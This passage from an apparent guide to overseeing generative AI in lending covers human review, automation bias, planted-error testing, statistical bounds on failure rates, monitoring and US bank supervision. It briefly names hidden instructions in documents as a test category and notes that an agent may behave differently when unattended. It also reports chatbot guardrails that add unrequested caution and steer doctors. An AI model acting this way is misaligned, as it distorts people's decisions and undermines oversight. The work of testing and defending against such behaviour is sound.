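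A person in the loop approves each output before anyone uses it. A person on the loop monitors a stream of outputs and can intervene. Darapaneni and colleagues add a third position, over the loop, for someone who sets objectives and reviews overall results. Monitoring takes less time than approving every output, but it relies on vigilance, which fades when people only watch.

The choice depends on how easily the lender can reverse an error, how many outputs there are, and how much harm an error does.

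| Task at the lender | Reversible | Volume | Harm from an error | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a missing bank statement | Easily | High | Small | On the loop |
| Answering general questions by chatbot | Usually | High | Usually small | On the loop |
| Extracting figures for the scorecard | Until the decision goes out | High | Sometimes large | In the loop for risky files, on the loop for the rest |
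| Advising an underwriter to refuse someone | With difficulty | Low | Large | In the loop |
| Paying a loan into a newly changed account | Rarely | Low | Large | In the loop |

With monitoring, the harm grows until someone notices the fault. If an update to the model makes 10% of the lender's 500 daily files wrong and the monitor notices after three days, the lender will have processed 150 bad files. Holding letters and payments for one day would let the lender recall the last 50, but every applicant would have to wait an extra day.

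### What people do with wrong advice

Most of the experimental evidence comes from medicine. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), which is about consumer lending, points to a lack of empirical understanding of how human review works in practice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, and the difference after adjustment was 14 percentage points.

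The average includes three cases with sound advice. If those cases contributed nothing to the gap, the physicians did about 28 points worse on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model. The effect on those who read the bad advice was therefore probably larger.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If the lender's staff reviewed every case file, they would see much longer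 error-free runs than those first ten mammograms, because 98% of the files are sound.

These experiments used far more wrong advice than a good model would give. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 of the 5,264 (0.6%), and only 12 met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. These numbers are low in large part because the model gave users few wrong predictions to adopt.

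In the largest experiment on lending, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, and some had a model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

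The professionals followed both models at the same low rate. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the biased model still shifted their preference from women, whom they had favoured without AI, to men. Reviewers can therefore ignore most of a model's advice and still pass on its bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this work that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

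### When people and models do better together

The experiment closest to the lender's work had a better result. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for checking debt collection cases in which the debtor hasn't responded. The court must confirm that the debt buyer's papers meet a list of legal requirements. The assistant recommends an answer on each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. In a randomised trial, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time.

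| Requirement | Accuracy, person alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant did better than either alone on six of the seven requirements, though their lead over the assistant alone was small and could be due to chance. The biggest gains came on requirements that involved searching many pages for one fact, because checking a quoted passage is quicker than finding it. Extracting an applicant's income is the same kind of task. The assistant didn't help students find breaks in the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning. They caught half of those defects with or without it, although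 there were only six.

Adding a person doesn't always produce more accurate results than using the model alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found that physicians scored 75% on difficult diagnoses with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with a customised GPT-4. The model alone scored at least 87%, which was not statistically significantly different from the assisted physicians' scores. A firm that adds a reviewer to raise accuracy should check that accuracy improves.

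### Cautious guardrails that steer decisions

A model can also influence people without giving an answer a reviewer would correct. For *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered outpatients at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, a chatbot to use before their appointments. The main analysis covers 11,666 visits in June and early July 2025.

The chatbot was much more cautious about medicines than about tests. It attached a warning to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 69.7% of its mentions of general medication. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. It brought up testing in 58.2% of exchanges, while patients did so in only 8.5%.

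Offering patients the chatbot reduced the share of visits in which doctors wrote a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. For those patients, using it reduced prescriptions by an estimated 27 points and increased testing by an estimated 16 points. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input.

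Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to defensive guardrails. A developer may face legal trouble if its model recommends a drug that harms someone, but patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. Six other models gave similar advice. They recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions and medicines in 10% to 56%, which suggests that developers' choices matter as well as medical evidence. The experiment randomised access to the chatbot rather than the guardrails, so this explanation is an inference. The patients may also have benefited, because overprescribing is common in China and their total spending did not change significantly.

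A lender could create the same effect by instructing its model to suggest requesting more documents whenever a self-employed applicant's income is uncertain. Each suggestion would look prudent to the underwriter, but self-employed applicants would get more requests and some would withdraw. Reviewing files one at a time would not reveal this. The lender could measure it by withholding the suggestions from a random half of cases, as with the notes to underwriters, and comparing how many applicants withdraw in each half.

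### The cost of 670 flags

Checking the 670 flagged files alone takes 67 hours a month, at six minutes a file. That is a little under half of one full-time job, or about 33 files and just over three hours of work each day. If each of the 144 errors that reviewers find takes another 15 minutes to fix, for instance because someone has to call an employer, the total rises to 103 hours.

Cutting the check to four minutes would save 22 hours, or about $2,200 at the earlier cost of $10 per six-minute review. If reviewers then caught 70% of errors instead of 80%, another 18 bad files would get through, costing $3,600 at $200 each. The saving would show up in this month's staffing figures, but most of the losses would come later.

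Reviewers' attention is harder to plan for than their time. On an average day, a reviewer finds nothing wrong in about 24 of the 33 files and may come to expect no errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem, the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

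Taking a majority vote increased the share of errors that reviewers missed. If three independent reviewers each miss 60% of errors, the majority misses 65%. If any one of them can stop a file, they miss only 22%, though they also stop more files that have no errors. A lender that wants second opinions on its riskiest files should therefore let either reviewer stop a file.

The prevalence effect also means that even a guard with poor precision can help its reviewers, because it raises the share of bad files they see from 2% to 27%. The students were looking at images, so the size of the effect may differ for bank statements.

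Telling reviewers which flags deserve most attention may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians in which three of six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average from three different models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't show which cue helped. The lender could display each file's estimated risk and the figure that caused the flag.

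### What reviewers need

Reviewers need access to the sources, because the $900 transfer looks wrong only in the bank statement. But a citation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a model's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder.

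A link to the $900 deposit would be a convincing citation of this kind because the deposit does appear in the statement. The review screen should therefore prompt the reviewer to check whether the deposit is wages, as well as whether it is in the statement.

A more elaborate interface does not remove the need to ask reviewers a good question. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people with the richest interface followed correct advice more often than those with the simplest (77.4% against 67.8%), but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). They were more willing to agree but no better at telling good advice from bad. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new interface for checking an agent's work made people faster and more confident but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

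Reviewers also need enough time. Staff at the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied spend an average of four minutes on a case, which has about 55 pages and over a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 cases, the court rejected none on the requirements the researchers audited, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Law students working without AI caught 8 of 11 such defects in the trial. They had up to ten minutes, but they also had training and a checklist, so time may explain only part of the difference.

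Reviewers need the authority to overrule the model in practice as well as on paper. In interviews, the professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The lender should write down the grounds for an override and make sure that reviewers don't miss their targets because they used them. Reviewers may also use this authority to act on their prejudices. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a lender who receives a favourable but uncertain prediction and refuses the loan anyway, and warns that such overrides may fall mainly on protected groups. The lender should log overrides and compare them across groups.

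There is only weak evidence for having reviewers form a view before they see the model's, though many people recommend it. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant overall. The trial did not include planted errors, so it can't show whether answering first protects people from bad advice. Answering first offers limited protection at best, since all the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues did so and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the model disagreed.

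If reviewers enter an applicant's income from the statements before seeing the model's figure, the lender can also count how often they then change a right answer to a wrong one. A sample of files is enough, and doing this for every file would take up much of the time the model saves. The model should also produce its figure without seeing the reviewer's answer. Everett and colleagues saw signs that their model's supposedly independent analysis drew on what the physician had already written.

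Finally, the lender can add test files with known mistakes to the queue and have staff remove them before any decision goes out. If it adds 20 a month, which take two hours to review, and reviewers catch 14, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. After six months at the same rate, the range narrows to between 62% and 78%. The test files should include mistakes like the $900 transfer, because otherwise reviewers who catch only misplaced decimal points would score too high.

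Seeding test errors may also improve the reviews. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Workers also received images with known answers and got feedback on them. When the share of these known images showing cancerous cells was raised from 20% to 50%, workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. The lender should therefore tell reviewers promptly which test errors they missed, and watch for a rise in false alarms.

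### Who answers for an approved file

Human review may protect the lender more than the applicant. A team that corrects 30% of the bad files it sees approves the other 70%, or 126 a month. When one of those applicants complains, the lender can name an employee who approved the file, even if that employee had little chance of finding the mistake.

Darapaneni and colleagues describe a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. A reviewer with 33 files a day and no access to the bank statements meets neither requirement. The manager who set the daily target and the head of model risk who approved the guard come closer. The lender should therefore make one of them responsible for the reviewers' catch rate and record who saw each month's result.

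If that rate stays at 30% after the lender has improved the conditions, requiring more signatures won't help. The lender would do better to have a second person enter the income without seeing the first figure and let code compare the two. Any review the law requires must continue, but the lender shouldn't count it as a safeguard until the test errors show that it works.

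## Testing and monitoring the guardrails

The lender can use planted errors to test the automatic guardrails as well as the reviewers. It puts files with known mistakes through the whole system and counts how many mistakes go uncaught. It should do this before launch and after every change, and then keep monitoring the system, because documents, applicants and hosted models all change over time.

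### Building the test set

Public benchmarks can't replace tests on the lender's own documents. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), who validate generative systems for financial firms, call benchmarks "sampling instruments" in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*. They advise a firm to define what counts as correct, incomplete or unsafe before choosing any measure. The lender's staff would have to agree whether omitting one of three late payments from a summary is an error. If they don't, two testers could report different miss rates for the same files.

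A random sample of past applications, checked by staff against the documents, shows how often errors occur in practice. But 1,000 such files would contain only about 20 with errors, too few to measure how often the guardrails miss them. So the lender also needs several hundred files with errors, taken from complaints and past corrections where possible, with errors planted in the rest. The test set should include unusual but honest cases as well as attacks. In tests by Verma and colleagues, edge cases produced more failures than adversarial prompts, which the models tended to refuse.

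Misses and false blocks need separate rates. A guardrail that never stopped anything would be right about 98% of the lender's files and would miss every bad one. The miss rate should also be split by type of error, as in this illustrative test of 400 bad files:

| Error | Files | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented document | 100 | 1 |
| Figure copied from the wrong line | 100 | 3 |
| Instruction hidden in a document | 100 | 2 |
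| Income misinterpreted, like the $900 transfer | 100 | 34 |

The overall miss rate of 10% depends on the mix of errors that the testers happened to choose. At that rate, the lender should expect 20 misses among the 200 bad files a month. If half of the real errors are misinterpretations, the rate is 18% and the lender should expect 36.

### Testing the layers separately and together

Testing each layer alone shows where a fault lies, while testing the whole system also finds faults between layers, such as when a guard flags a file correctly but the routing code never sends it to staff. Payzun and colleagues would also examine intermediate steps, since a correct final answer can hide a faulty step. For example, a case file might show the right income even though the model took it from another customer's statement.

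The lender can measure what a layer contributes by switching it off, rerunning the same bad files and counting the extra misses. Small tests rarely settle which of two designs is better. Verma and colleagues saw unsafe actions in 7.7% of simulated agent tasks with the check on proposed actions described earlier, 8.1% with a check on the text alone, and 7.1% when the agent could also revise a blocked plan. Even with 1,600 tasks under each arrangement, these differences could easily be due to chance.

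Testing each layer separately can sometimes put an upper bound on the whole system's failure rate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a result that does this without assuming that layers fail independently. If an error gets through only when three layers all miss it, and each layer has passed 1,000 tests without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the system's failure rate is ln(20) / 3,000, or about 0.1%. The result requires every layer to have a perfect test record, so it is of little use for a guard model that misses one error in ten.

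### What zero failures show

Some failures are serious enough that the lender wants almost none, such as a letter containing another applicant's data. Suppose it tests 3,000 applications and finds no such letter. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

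For 3,000 tests the bound is about 0.1%, which still allows up to 10 such letters in 10,000 applications.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound | Bad cases this allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 57 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 14 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Small test suites often find no failures even when the failure rate is too high. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing 520 tests without a failure, and a 12% chance of passing 2,100, the size of the largest of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed. At a failure rate of 1%, 299 tests are enough to reduce that chance below 5%, so small test suites work well for detecting common failures.

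The same arithmetic applies to giving an agent more freedom. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) criticises the rule that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals, since ten successes cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Even at a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. The agent was also under review during the ten approved actions, and may perform differently when unattended.

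If the lender finds one failure in its 3,000 tests, the bound rises to about 0.16%. The lender may then fix the fault and test a fresh batch, but it can't keep testing new batches until one has no failures and report only that one. If the fixes left the true failure rate at 0.1%, ten fresh batches would still give a 40% chance of at least one with no failures. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that an audit whose length depends on its results needs a different, sequential method.

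### When the builder writes the tests

The bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real applications. Test cases written by the people who built the system often meet neither condition.

Suppose the builder writes 120 templates and makes 25 versions of each, giving 3,000 cases. If the model handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the others, so the later versions add less information. A standard correction for m versions per template, with a correlation of ρ between their results, is

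> effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 cases provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 0.34%, or 34 bad letters in 10,000. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends also reporting a bound from a statistical model that includes the correlation.

A worse problem is that builders test for the failures they thought of, which are also the ones they built guardrails against. Suppose 2% of real applications include a handwritten payslip, the model misreads 30% of those, and none of the builder's 3,000 test cases contains one. The test finds no failures and gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, while the true rate is 0.6%, or 60 files a month. More cases from the same builder would lower the bound without preventing any of the 60 errors. As Kaur points out, a test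 with no failures sets no limit on failures in real use unless something links the test cases to real ones.

Researchers can measure the gap between tests and real use. Kaur compared two public test sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most of the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent real attacks.

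The simplest way for the lender to link its tests to real applications is to sample its own recent ones at random. Someone outside the product team should draw the sample and keep part of it from the builders, who could otherwise tune the system to pass. Handwritten cases remain useful for failures too rare to appear in a sample, but the lender shouldn't use them to calculate a bound for real applications. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) acknowledges that its handwritten tests have no principled guarantee of coverage, and that how to get one remains an open question.

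### Comparing groups of applicants

A bound for all applicants can be nearly meaningless for a small group. If 150 of the 3,000 clean tests involve documents in Spanish, the upper bound for applicants who submit Spanish documents is about 2%, twenty times the overall bound.

Differences in miss rates between groups also take many files to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the guardrails miss 10% of errors in one group and 20% in another, the lender needs about 200 bad files from each. If a group submits 1,000 applications a month and 2% of the files are bad, collecting 200 would take ten months. Planting errors is the only quick way to get enough bad files, and testers should plant the same errors in both groups' files so that the comparison is fair. False blocks are easier to compare because sound files are plentiful.

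### Repeating the same test

A single run can't show whether a model would give the same answer again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average score fell to 86%.

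The stricter score penalises even occasional mistakes. If a model gets a question right in c of its six runs, the chance that four runs picked from those six are all correct is

> C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Five correct runs out of six give 5/15, or one third. The score for a family multiplies this chance across its four variants.

On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a test reveals unstable answers but not those that are consistently wrong, so the lender also needs files with verified figures. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems. Results within a family had a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models, so the 0.1 assumed for the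 builder's templates is plausible.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its strict score by only 3 points on vision tasks, compared with 42 on mathematical and symbolic tasks. A lender that reads photographed payslips may therefore gain little by paying for more reasoning. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that earlier models had failed, so the error rates can't be applied to bank statements.

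The lender could take 200 verified files, make four versions of each (for instance a download, a photograph, a copy with the pages reordered and one with a reworded letter) and run every version five times. Code can compare the 4,000 results with the verified income. Five runs will often miss occasional errors, since a mistake that occurs one time in ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in any of them. Chishti and colleagues saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, and left open how many runs are enough.

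### Watching the system after launch

After launch, the lender should have staff check a random sample of the files its guardrails accept, because nobody else will look at them. The earlier guard passes 9,330 files a month, 20 of them bad, so a sample of 300 would contain no bad files in about half of months. *SignalCount* (2026), on counting records in large collections, explains that finding none of the records sought in a sample only sets an upper limit on how common they are. Here the 95% upper limit is 1%, or about 93 bad files a month, so the lender should combine several months of samples before concluding much.

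Staff will find more errors if they also check files with low confidence scores. In tests by Verma and colleagues, 26.2% of outputs in the lowest quarter for confidence failed, compared with 0.56% in the highest quarter. The random sample is still needed because only it can reveal errors in files with high scores.

Alarms can catch sudden changes sooner. The lender's guard flags about 33 of 500 files on a normal day, and that number would rarely fall below 17 or rise above 50 by chance. If a faulty update made 10% of files wrong and the guard could detect the errors, it would flag about 67 files on the first day. If the new errors resembled the $900 transfer and the guard could not detect them, the number of flags would barely change. A daily random sample of 15 accepted files would have a 79% chance of including at least one of these undetected errors, though the person checking would still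 have to recognise it.

Slow changes are harder to notice. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right output for the same input changes. A new payslip format is data drift, while a lender's decision to start counting regular overtime as income is concept drift, which also makes the expected answers in the lender's old tests wrong.

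### Rerunning tests after a change

A change to the model, the prompt, the search system or a guardrail should trigger a new round of tests. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing on both a fixed set of cases, which makes versions comparable, and a fresh set, which reflects current applications. It measures drift as the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as accepting a file or sending it to a person. Unlike the flip rate described earlier, this measure needs no verified data, but it does not detect changes in content. For example, if both versions accept a file and only the new one reports an income of $3,300, the measured drift is zero.

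Improvement in one area can hide deterioration in another. In tests by Verma and colleagues, GPT-5.3 produced fewer unsatisfactory texts than GPT-5.2 (9.4% against 17.0%) but took unsafe actions about twice as often (16.8% against 8.0%). Chishti and colleagues therefore propose testing each kind of risk separately and blocking an update if any category falls below its own minimum. For example, a lender could require that all records be valid and that no letter contain another applicant's data. In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, Chishti and colleagues found that structured outputs changed more between versions than login code did. They set their thresholds by intuition, and meeting a minimum of "no failures" shows little unless enough tests are run.

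The lender also has to catch unannounced changes to a hosted model. Chishti and colleagues cite bugs that Anthropic documented in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The lender can check for such changes by running the same 50 files through the model every night. One changed answer may be random, so the lender should rerun that file several times before raising an alarm.

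### When to suspend the system

The lender should decide in advance what will make it stop, because a team under pressure to clear applications will find reasons to carry on. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The two call for different triggers, as in this illustrative plan:

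| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 17 or more than 50 flags in a day | Check 30 more accepted files that day |
| Two bad files in a daily sample of 15 | Hold letters and payments, and rerun the fixed tests |
| One letter with another applicant's data | Suspend the system at once |
| The log stops recording | Stop processing until it works |

A single serious privacy breach justifies suspension because the lender can't wait for enough breaches to estimate a rate. Two bad files in a sample of 15 would be very unlikely at the normal rate of one in 470, so false alarms should be rare.

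Suspension works only if staff have practised it. The lender could switch off the document reader on a quiet afternoon and time how long staff take to start entering figures by hand. The plan should also name who may restart the system and which tests it must pass first.

### What a decision record must hold

When an applicant complains, the lender has to reconstruct what happened, perhaps a year later. Running the file again isn't enough, because the model may give a different answer or the provider may have retired it. The record must therefore contain the original outputs. For the applicant with the $900 transfer, it might look like this:

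| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Her bank statements and letters, the credit bureau record, and any text the model retrieved |
| Versions | The generative model, system instructions, guard model, written policy and scorecard |
| Original output | An income of $3,300, with the page it came from |
| Scores and thresholds | A reliability score of 910, against a cut-off of 700 for review |
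| Overrides | None; otherwise who changed what, when and why |
| Decision and reasons | 180 points, approved; after a refusal, also the reason codes, the comparison group and the final letter |

Each quarter, the lender can test its records by having someone outside the team use them to reconstruct 20 old decisions. If that person can't tell why a file skipped review, the records are incomplete.

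Privacy, however, limits how much the lender should keep. Morrison Foerster lists data minimisation, retention and deletion among the privacy considerations in the OCC's framework. The log can hold a reference to the applicant's folder and the coded fingerprint described earlier, instead of a second copy of each bank statement. The fingerprint can prove that a document hasn't changed, but the lender can't use it to recover a deleted document. After deletion, the record would still show an income of $3,300, but not that $900 of it came from the applicant's brother. The lender should therefore consider the time limits for complaints when setting the deletion date, and pause deletion while a case is in dispute.

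Test files raise the same problem, because the lender wants to keep real applications for years to compare versions. Replacing names and account numbers reduces the risk to applicants but can spoil the test. For example, giving the applicant and her brother unrelated surnames removes the clue that the $900 was a family transfer.

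## What financial supervisors expect

If the lender is a bank, examiners, who inspect its finances and controls on behalf of its supervisor, will also read its tests and records. Examiners enforce laws, but they also work from guidance, which describes practices that supervisors consider sound. Most of what supervisors have written about generative models is guidance, so its force depends on what happens to a bank that ignores it. Suppose the lender is a US national bank with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC supervises it, and federal guidance on models is mainly intended for banks of its size.

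### The April 2026 guidance on models

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance (OCC Bulletin 2026-13, Federal Reserve SR 26-2) on model risk, the risk of losses and bad decisions from relying on models. It replaced SR 11-7, the April 2011 guidance that banks had used to validate scorecards and other models. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had trusted models that underestimated how many investments could fail together. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models.

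The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes three parts of validation. A bank checks that the model's design and data make sense, compares its outputs with what later happened, and monitors whether it still performs well as customers and markets change. The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed. A bank should also validate models it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The amount of work depends on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for.

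The agencies define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software that doesn't use such theory.

A footnote in the guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The lender therefore still has to control its document reader, but the guidance doesn't describe how.

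The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model risk management leads a bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way. An examiner could not criticize the lender merely for validating its scorecard differently from the guidance, but could criticize it if that led to reckless lending.

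In April the agencies also planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, but the OCC's bulletin gave no date. A bank that relies on the exclusion should check the status of that request, because the responses could lead the agencies to change the exclusion.

### Which of the lender's tools count as models

The guidance contains no worked example of a system like the lender's, so this classification is an interpretation.

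| Part of the system | Covered by the April guidance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Yes | It uses statistics to estimate risk |
| Generative model that reads documents | No | The footnote excludes it |
| Rule that refuses anyone in bankruptcy | No | It is a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it |
| Cut-off of 160 points | The code no, the choice of 160 probably | Lenders usually choose a cut-off from estimated default rates |
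| Code that subtracts points to select reasons | Probably not | It does simple arithmetic |
| Guard model that returns only a probability | Arguably | It is a trained classifier that produces an estimate |
| Guard model that writes out its reasoning | Probably not | It is itself a generative model |

Guard models are the hardest to classify. Many of those that return only a probability are built from language models, so a bank could argue either way about whether they are covered. The same is true of output scorers. FICO's Trust Score is a statistical estimate, which suggests that it is covered, but the company's chief analytics officer describes the scorer as generative AI, which suggests otherwise. The bank should test all of these tools in the same way, because an undetected error does the same damage whichever tool was supposed to catch it.

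Because of the exclusion, the guidance would no longer cover a lender's credit decisions if the lender replaced its scorecard with a language model that approved or refused applicants. Fewer of the agencies' written principles would then apply, even though scorecards have decades of validation behind them and language models have shown racial disparities in several experiments.

As long as the scorecard remains in use, examiners can ask about the generative model indirectly, through the scorecard's validation. The agencies list input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk. The scorecard's income figures now come from the generative model, so whoever validates the scorecard can ask how often those figures are wrong. The lender should include its flip rate, which was 3.7% for cases near the cut-off, in the scorecard's validation file.

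Comparing predictions with outcomes, the usual test of a scorecard, would probably miss these errors. In the earlier example, they caused about 21 wrongful approvals and 90 wrongful refusals a month among applicants near the cut-off. Suppose the lender approves 7,000 loans a month and 5% of them, or 350, default. Even if the 21 wrongly approved borrowers defaulted at three times the normal rate, they would add only about two defaults. The 90 people wrongly refused would leave no repayment record.

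### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework to help its examiners assess the systems the April guidance leaves out. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", a term taken from Executive Order 14434, published on 2 October. Elsewhere the term usually means AI far more capable than any human, but the OCC uses it for the technologies that federal law had called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". An ordinary fraud classifier therefore counts as super intelligence, although the framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

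The framework groups sixteen components, such as privacy, testing and vendor risk, into six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The last column below illustrates what the lender could show an examiner.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | The lender's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | A document that limits the model to extracting figures, summarising and drafting letters |
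| Risk | What happens if an output is wrong | The flip rate near the cut-off |
| Control | What prevents unsafe or unauthorised actions | Access limits, output checks and staff review of low-scoring files |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager responsible for the reviewers' catch rate |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | A timed drill in which staff enter figures by hand |
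| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Tests with planted errors, and old decisions reconstructed from the log |

For the first pillar, Morrison Foerster lists what a bank may document before it launches a system, including what the system is not designed to do, who or what may start it, which data it may access, and when a person should review or suspend it. The lender could use this record to show that a loan officer who asked the document reader for a recommendation was using it outside its approved purpose.

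The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls "could increase" with the consequences of a failure or misuse. A bank may rank its systems by those consequences, by how much autonomy they have, and by how closely people oversee them, more than by their technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. At the lender, a short script that pays out loans could send all 350 of a day's payments to the wrong accounts.

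The document reader is harder to rank, but on the OCC's criteria it probably belongs well above the chatbot and below an agent that pays out money. Its figures can change who gets a loan, and most reach the scorecard without a person checking them. However, it takes no action outside the case file, and the lender can correct its errors until the decision goes out.

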